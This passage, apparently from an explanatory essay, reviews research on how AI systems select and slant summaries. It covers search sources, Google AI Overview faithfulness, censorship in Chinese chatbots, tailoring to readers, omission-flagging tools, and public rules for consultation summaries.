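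An AI tool that searches the web has to choose sources before it can summarise them. A fact on a page the tool never opens can reach the summary only if it is also on a page the tool does open, or if the model learned it in training.

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced this choice for the newsletter Free Systems during the US midterm elections. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race each day, and recorded what the models searched for, read and cited.

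The models searched for different things and cited different sources. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. The news outlet used most was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

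Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This probably overstates how much their answers differed, because two models can find the same fact on different pages, and Yahoo carries articles from many other outlets. But the difference in sources affects who can influence an answer. A candidate who rewrites a campaign website has a chance of changing what GPT tells voters, but very little chance of changing what Claude tells them. The audit shows that each system's choice of sources determines what it has to summarise, but not that any company favoured a candidate.

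### Publishers who block AI, and publishers who don't

Publishers can also keep their work out of the sources a summary draws on. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content, and it is absent from ChatGPT's news answers, according to *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries, and the AI search tool Perplexity used it for 36%. OpenAI told City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News and that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources.

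The Guardian, by contrast, has a paid agreement with OpenAI. Press Gazette quotes IPPR's concern that such deals could make licensed publications more prominent and shut out smaller ones. This is possible, but the analysis can't separate the effect of payment from other reasons a model might cite a newspaper. Google's Gemini cited the Guardian in 53% of its answers, so a deal with OpenAI can't be the only reason for the Guardian's prominence.

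In Japan, a political party may have benefited because major news outlets block AI tools. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters. When these voters held left-wing views, every model tended to recommend the Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's website, which includes its newspaper and, unlike the major news outlets, is open to AI tools. When asked directly, models often classified the party newspaper as independent journalism.

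The explanation is plausible, but the results for Grok fit it badly. Its two versions cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet their recommendations swung furthest towards the Communist Party. When Miyazaki and Hall let Grok search the social network X as well as the web, the Communist Party's share of recommendations fell by only 1 percentage point, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the party's own website. A more direct test would hide that website from the models or give them the blocked newspapers. A summary of the same pages also might not have the same slant as voting advice, which is a judgement about what someone should do.

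### One claim in nine without support

Google describes its AI Overviews as backed up by top web results. To test this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 popular searches from a US location in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the overviews into single claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages:

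| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels cover 11.0% of claims. "Omitted" here means that the cited pages don't contain support for the claim, so the study measures faithfulness, not how much of those pages the overviews left out.

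The true rate may be lower. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims were also wrongly flagged, because the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The program's labels seem reliable, since people agreed with them for 98 of 100 sampled claims.

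The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times and found that the linked pages didn't back up 56% of the correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. This is closer to Xu and colleagues' result than it looks, because Oumi counted whole answers rather than individual claims. In Xu and colleagues' data, an average overview contains 13 claims, so about 58% of overviews had at least one that was unsupported. Google said that Oumi's study had "serious holes" and, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, objected that the test questions came from a flawed OpenAI benchmark.

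Google also controls which pages an overview draws on and whether one appears at all, regardless of whether its claims are right. On average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. These sites scored slightly higher on a measure of credibility than the cited sites that did appear there. Overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics, 26.6% of those about health and 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure. Google acknowledges that it limits overviews on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't publish the criteria.

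The European Commission has opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI, and Britain's competition regulator has proposed changes to Google's search services. The Commission's case concerns possible anticompetitive conduct, so it may not affect which facts a summary includes.

### What the developer can change

Researchers have to give different models the same source to isolate the developer's influence. Huang and colleagues did this with their balanced sets of news articles. Left-leaning content made up 44 to 54% of the summaries by the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, while right-leaning content made up about 50 to 56% of those by Meta's Llama 3 models. If the program that labelled the summaries favoured one side, it probably did so for both companies' models, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone. This difference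 shows that a developer's choices can affect a summary's politics, but not that the developer intended the effect. Alibaba's largest model leaned towards the centre-right, unlike its smaller ones.

Developers can also steer a finished model with standing instructions that users usually don't see. When Vijay and colleagues instructed their models to take a Democratic or a Republican viewpoint, the models wrote recognisably different summaries of the same article. A company could therefore influence summaries this way, but none of these studies found one secretly telling its model to favour one side.

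There is more evidence about the opinions models state when asked. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models ideological personas and then a political questionnaire. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model's answers in the expected direction, but left-wing libertarian ones had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers. A persona might have less effect on a summary, because the source limits what a faithful summary can contain.

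Miyazaki and Hall cite a White House call for AI systems "free from ideological bias" and public commitments to political neutrality from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are statements of intent, and a company's model could be neutral in the opinions it gives but still write summaries that lean one way.

### Do a country's rules change its models' summaries?

China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that the law forbids. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 sensitive queries, each in three written forms, to five Chinese chatbots. They found that the services blocked some queries on arrival, withheld some search results and removed some answers after the model had written them. In some cases, nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer before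 an error message replaced it.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) found similar filtering in a newer test. The test used 200 prompts based on factual statements critical of China, and the Chinese company Moonshot blocked 55 of them before its model could answer.

A model can also leave information out of an answer without showing an error message. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the model mentioned sensitive material in its written reasoning and then omitted or reworded it in the final answer. In those cases, the answer resembled a selective summary of the model's own reasoning.

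Short answers can look like censorship too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the models that most often left out politicians' crimes also tended to write less. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found that the gap between Chinese and other models shrank on less sensitive questions, which points to politics as a cause. But the paper cautions that its comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the gap.

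The evidence above concerns answers to questions. *R1dacted* (2025), the most direct test of summaries, had a different result. The researchers had already found that DeepSeek's R1 model censored its answers to thousands of direct questions about China. They then asked it to summarise English translations of 1,965 articles from an archive of texts deleted in China, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no evidence of censorship in the summaries.

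This suggests that a model can refuse to discuss an event from memory and still summarise a text about it. The distinction is easy to miss because people use the word "summarise" for both tasks. *R1dacted* also describes a model from Alibaba that refused to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, but the user hadn't supplied a text. The test of R1 was limited to English sources. The researchers also don't explain how they checked for missing facts, so the test is better evidence against outright refusals than against omissions. They ran the model themselves, and found that Chinese companies' websites add stricter filters, which could block a summary that the model would have written.

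Models from different countries sometimes rate the same text differently. In *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025), Chinese models gave articles about the US lower scores for structural quality than Western models gave articles about China. A model might give less room to an article it rates lower when summarizing several, but the study tested only ratings.

A government may also influence models built in other countries through the text they are trained on. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This evidence also concerns answers rather than summaries, so government influence on summaries of a given text is possible but has not been shown.

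### The person who asks

Users have the most obvious influence, though they may not notice it. In Miyazaki and Hall's experiment, stating a view on a policy changed the chance that a model would recommend a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while a voter's gender, region and type of area changed it by 0.5 to 7 points. It makes sense for voting advice to depend on the voter's views, but a summary of an election debate shouldn't, unless the user asks for one side.

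The wording of a search can contain an assumption. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, entered searches based on conspiracy theories, including one about "15-minute cities", where people live close to shops and services. On that subject, 12.5% of Google's overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One search contrasted 15-minute cities with "smart cities control", and the overview discussed surveillance. This shows that a summary can reflect the slant of a search, but measuring the effect of the wording would require a neutral search on the same subject for comparison.

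Wording may even affect whether a summary appears. In Xu and colleagues' data, Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Part of this gap probably comes from what people want to find out, since someone who types two team names wants a score, while someone who asks "why" wants an explanation. Length matters too, as overviews appeared for 38.7% of non-question searches of six or more words. If the phrasing itself has an effect, one resident could get a summary about the cycle lane while another who wants to know the same thing gets a list of links.

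## What makes summaries fairer or better suited to their use?

The wording of a request can slant a summary by accident, but users can also choose their words to get a summary that suits them better. Take the invented drug trial, whose summary has room for two facts, and compare two prompts:

- "Summarise this trial report in two sentences."
- "I'm deciding whether to prescribe this drug to an 80-year-old. In two sentences, tell me how much it helped patients and whether the trial included people that age."

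The short prompt leaves the choice of facts to the model's default. The longer one names the reader, the decision and the questions the summary must answer. A model that follows it will report the average benefit and the exclusion of over-75s, which is the best pair of facts for this doctor. But to write that prompt, the doctor had to know that age might matter. The longer prompt also makes the summary less likely to mention the rare serious harm, because the doctor didn't ask about it. Adding "tell me anything else that could change my decision" might help, but the model would again choose some of the facts.

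Experts notice when a summary serves the wrong purpose. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one doctor wanted to know how to approach a patient's problem but got a list of therapies, and another called a summary "oddly surgery-heavy". The specialists valued summaries whose writer seemed to anticipate the questions that come up in the clinic.

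### Do models adapt to a stated purpose?

*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 followed instructions about length and narrative voice when they wrote short abstracts, but had much less success with long summaries for the general public. *Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) found that even Llama 3.3 70B often missed length targets for meeting transcripts, which are harder to summarize.

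Only the reader can say whether a summary's content was useful, so Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students. The volunteers described their expertise and then asked a total of 140 questions from their own work. For each question, software found ten paper abstracts. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each summarised the abstracts twice, once with the volunteer's description and once without. The volunteers then compared the summaries in pairs, without knowing which was which.

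Cachola and colleagues estimated that a tailored DeepSeek summary had about a 65% chance of beating an untailored one (odds of 1.86). The confidence interval runs from 50% to 77%, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. The researchers suggest that Llama was worse at tailoring, but their main evidence is that its tailored summaries did badly against DeepSeek's untailored ones, which could mean that DeepSeek wrote better summaries. Their coefficients imply that a tailored Llama summary had about a 58% chance of beating an untailored Llama summary, so tailoring may have helped both models a little.

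The team also checked whether automatic scores could predict the volunteers' choices. Agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the scores relied on a model's prediction of what a reader with that background would need, and both did slightly worse than chance. The test was unfair to some older scores, which need a reference answer for comparison and were given only a list of paper titles. Even so, developers will probably have to ask readers whether tailoring works.

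How a model uses the description may matter too. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) had a model answer a set of questions as if it were the reader before it chose what to include from a meeting. Five annotators rated how badly the summaries missed the reader's goals. These summaries averaged 2, compared with 3.5 when the model was only told to tailor the summary. The test covered only 20 meetings, and the annotators judged on behalf of readers described in a profile.

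A hospital can also decide in advance which questions a summary should answer. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, guided a model with a list of the information that matters for a particular disease, starting with heart failure. They tested the summaries by having physicians use them to answer questions about the patients. With such a list, each doctor doesn't have to think of every question. The list is also more specific than a general request for accuracy, which had the opposite effect for several models. But somebody has to write it, and it may not cover a heart patient's other illnesses.

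### A separate summary for each side

A reader who wants to understand a dispute could ask for one summary of each side. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested this with the PoliSum collection, introduced in a 2024 version of the paper. The collection comes from The Flip Side, a newsletter that prints passages by commentators from the American left and right with a short summary of each side. For each of 907 issues, a model received about ten unlabelled passages and had to write one sentence on the left's view and one on the right's.

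GPT-4o and the larger Llama models drew mostly on passages from the side they were summarising. Three weaker models drew about equally on both sides, and BART relied on right-wing passages even when it summarised the left. All 11 models used the first passage more than later ones. Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries above the newsletter's own summaries, but GPT-4o's were twice as long, which left more room for reasons.

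Deas and McKeown conclude that every model struggled to be faithful to the intended side. They rely on automatic scores, and their own example gives reason to doubt those scores. Two summaries of an attorney general's testimony contained no noticeable errors, yet a program called AlignScore gave the left's summary 0.8 out of 100 and the right's 94.4.

### How to test the tests

Ri and colleagues therefore began by checking which scores deserve trust. They built summaries whose correct scores they already knew:

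1. Five annotators highlighted the most important excerpts in 50 political articles, and a language model rewrote each excerpt as a short key point.
2. The researchers combined some of these points with false ones, which either reversed a real point or came from the opposing side.
3. From these ingredients, they calculated each summary's coverage, which is the share of the article's key points that it includes, and its faithfulness:

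faithfulness = (true key points in the summary) / (all points in the summary)

Suppose opponents of the cycle lane say it would remove parking, slow the buses and cost too much. According to a bad summary, they worry about parking and buses but think the lane would save money and make cycling safer. The summary contains two of their three points, so its coverage is 2/3. Two of its four points are theirs, so its faithfulness is 1/2.

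On 370 such summaries, the common scores did poorly. ROUGE, which counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.47 with correct coverage and BERTScore had 0.53, while a language model that rated coverage from 1 to 5 had 0.71. For faithfulness, the correlations were 0.33 for ROUGE, 0.37 for BERTScore, 0.65 for AlignScore and 0.71 for a language model. ROUGE and BERTScore probably did poorly because a reversed claim keeps most of its words, as when "the lane would cost money" becomes "the lane would save money".

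The common scores still worked for comparing coverage. Given two summaries of the same article, BERTScore picked the one with better coverage 82% of the time, and the language model did so 74% of the time.

### Choosing the best of nine

With better scores available, Ri and colleagues compared ways of getting a better summary from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In one prompting method, the model revised its own draft several times. In another, several copies of the model read and responded to each other's drafts. In a third method, called reranking, the model wrote nine summaries, a different model scored them for coverage and faithfulness, and the software kept the highest-scoring one.

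The researchers also tried preference training. They used the scores to make pairs of better and worse summaries, then trained the model to favour the better one of each pair. This needed no human ratings. Annotators then counted the key points in summaries from each method:

| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
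| Revising its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate between copies | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Best of nine | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Preference training | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking helped more than prompting, so the model could already write a better summary but didn't do so reliably on the first attempt. Preference training did best on all three measures, but its summaries still omitted more than half the key points, perhaps because a very short summary has no room for four. The results also varied so much between summaries that the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

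With both remedies, someone still has to decide what the sides are. If the only sides are "for" and "against", the residents who reported the hazard for blind people would probably be counted as opponents, although some of them might welcome the lane if the council moved the bus stop. Separate summaries also don't show how many people are on each side. Splitting up the work doesn't remove every imbalance either. In the European Parliament debates, summarising each speech first reduced the effect of speaking order but not the differences between parties.

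### Shuffling, counting and mapping

Deas and McKeown ran each model twice, starting once with a left-wing passage and once with a right-wing one, and averaged the scores. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but any single summary is still affected by the order of its passages. A developer could help readers by generating summaries with the passages in several random orders and marking the points that appear in only some of them. An editor would then have to decide whether a point that appears in two of five summaries belongs in the final version.

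Counting coverage by group can reveal that a summary has neglected one, but only if someone has labelled the groups. When there are no labels, a map can help. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that places similar documents near each other and shows which ones a summary draws on. In a demonstration with 60 documents, a whole region of the map had no connection to the summary. The user still has to look at the neglected documents and decide whether they matter.

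Unlike ordinary summaries, the method in *Discovery-Oriented Faceting* (Li, 2026) searches a collection for unusual content and shows it to readers. It found very different material from a method that ranks content by coverage. Such a tool might well find the hazard at the bus stop, but it would also find trivial details such as the person who brews kombucha with the help of AI. Someone who knows the summary's purpose therefore has to decide which rare points are important.

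### Do readers follow links?

A link from each sentence to its source lets readers check a claim without searching the whole document. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes interfaces that link individual phrases, such as Traceable Texts. But most readers don't seem to use links much.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% when there was no overview. The researchers repeated the searches in April to check which ones produced overviews, so they may have misclassified some pages. They also counted only the first three cited links. Even with these limitations,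 clicks on cited sources are probably uncommon.

People check references somewhat more often in chatbots. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates among the systems studied. Users were highly satisfied with most systems, including one whose references were less accurate. The 30 people in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full.

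Skipping a link can be sensible when little depends on the answer. Links also help people who check summaries for a living, and a mistake that one of them reports can be corrected for everyone. But a link can only support a claim that the summary includes. If a summary omits that a study excluded people over 75, a doctor who clicks on the claim about average benefit may land in the results section and never see the exclusion in the methods.

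### Listing what was left out

Software can address this problem by listing what a summary omits. Under the drug-trial summary, for example, it could print "Not included: price, patients excluded, study method". The doctor could then ask about the excluded patients even if they hadn't suspected there were any. But a complete list for a long source would be far too long, so the software has to choose which omissions to show.

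The program by Lin and colleagues, which learned what matters from doctors' past summaries, found 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged importance instead. It costs only $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. But if doctors have habitually left out something that matters, such as a patient's difficulty getting to appointments, a program that learned from them would tend not to flag its omission.

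Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to guarantee that few omissions escape. Their software flags a source sentence if its scores for importance and for being missing from the summary both pass a threshold. It sets the thresholds using earlier documents, so as to limit

share missed = (important omissions without a flag) / (all important omissions)

The target was to miss an average of at most 15% of the omissions, with 95% confidence. The software met it on all five collections of medical texts and flagged about 90% of the omissions. But on the three collections with the longest sources, it flagged between 62% and 72% of all the source sentences. A doctor who has to read about two thirds of a record to check its summary may save little time over reading the whole record.

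Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried the flags in a study of 75 reviews. They marked 60.3% of the omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share found with the flags rises to 79.0% if it includes every omission the software flagged, even those the clinician ignored. Reviews took no longer with the flags. The clinicians' edits reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags, so there is no evidence yet that the flags improved the finished summaries.

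The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels for omissions, which it made using summaries written by people as a guide. Only 15% of the sentences that unaided clinicians marked as important omissions matched those labels, so the software could meet its target and still miss much of what a particular doctor considers important.

Checking for omissions can't replace checking for false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that LLM judges that worked through a checklist of the source's content were the best at detecting omissions in clinical notes and the worst at detecting invented statements. Adding a false diagnosis to a note doesn't remove any item on the checklist, so a judge using one can miss it.

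### A summary for one reader or for everyone?

There is a strong case for tailoring summaries when readers need different facts, as the doctor and the insurer do. But a tailored summary can also repeat what its reader already believes. If a supporter of the cycle lane gets only the safety argument, and an opponent gets only the arguments about parking and buses, both may like their summaries but learn nothing about why their neighbours disagree.

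*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) studied this risk with 200 Swiss court judgments. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised each judgment for a judge, for a lawyer on each side and for nobody in particular. The summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer of the facts. o1's summaries for defence lawyers averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries for nobody in particular, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space. In a small sample, three people with Swiss legal training judged all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors.

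A second measure gives a less dramatic picture. For each summary, the researchers calculated

favourability = (share of favourable facts included) − (share of unfavourable facts included)

Defence summaries scored only 0.01 to 0.04 in favour of the defence, while summaries for no particular reader scored about 0.05. The selection of facts therefore can't explain the slant people saw. It probably came more from the legal arguments and the wording, because the prompt for defence lawyers asked for arguments that would help a client.

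A lawyer who asks for a partisan summary knows what to expect. Cho and colleagues worry more about models that infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without being asked, though they didn't test this. Giving users control might help, but not everyone would use it in the same way. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) built a news recommender that showed people what it had inferred about their interests and let them change those inferences. Most users ended up with less extreme news, but some moved towards more extreme news.

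When everyone gets the same summary, people who disagree can argue about the same text, and an auditor can check it much more easily than many personalized ones. A shared summary can also be more balanced than what people would otherwise read, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* concluded from 41,331 summaries by three browsers. But any slant in a shared summary reaches every reader, and the best compromise between readers may suit none of them.

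### A fixed core with adjustable detail

One way to combine the two is to give every reader the same core and tailor the rest. The compaction remedy that attaches a user's standing instructions to every new summary works in a similar way, since some content stays whatever else changes. With the points from the drug-trial example and room for two facts, the options compare like this:

| Design | Doctor | Insurer | Regulator | Total |
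|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same two facts for everyone | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| Core: average benefit | 8 | 9 | 7 | 24 |
| Core: rare serious harm | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Fully tailored | 8 | 9 | 8 | 25 |

In the two middle rows, each reader gets the core fact and the one other fact worth most to them. If the core is the average benefit, the total is only one point lower than with full tailoring, but the doctor and the insurer don't learn about the serious harm. Making the harm the core lowers the total by four points, but everyone learns about it. A drug company's critics might reasonably prefer the second option, because a reader who is unaware of a danger can't ask about it.

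The numbers are invented. A real test would have to measure whether readers make better decisions and can still describe the other side's case. The interface should also show where the core ends, so readers know which part their neighbours have seen.

### Who should choose for a public decision?

People who summarise a report for their own use can set their own standard for what to include. A summary of a public consultation affects residents who will never read it, so the standard shouldn't be left to whoever writes the prompt. In a consultation on a cycle lane, the official in charge may want the lane built, and the software's supplier knows little about the street and doesn't answer to local voters. A vote among the 100 people who responded wouldn't be fair either, because the 80 supporters could choose a standard that leaves out the hazard to blind people.

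The elected council is the best candidate to set the rule, since voters can remove its members. It should do so in public before the responses arrive, after asking the groups that a bad decision could hurt most. For instance, it might require the core to include every reported safety hazard and the number of people who reported it, however few.

The council could then publish the draft summary and give respondents a week to point out what is missing. Residents know what they wrote, so each can spot whether their own argument is missing without reading the other 99 responses. Not everyone will check the draft, and the council can't restore every point without reproducing the whole consultation. But if it rejects a correction, it can publish the reason, and residents can challenge that reason before the vote on the lane.
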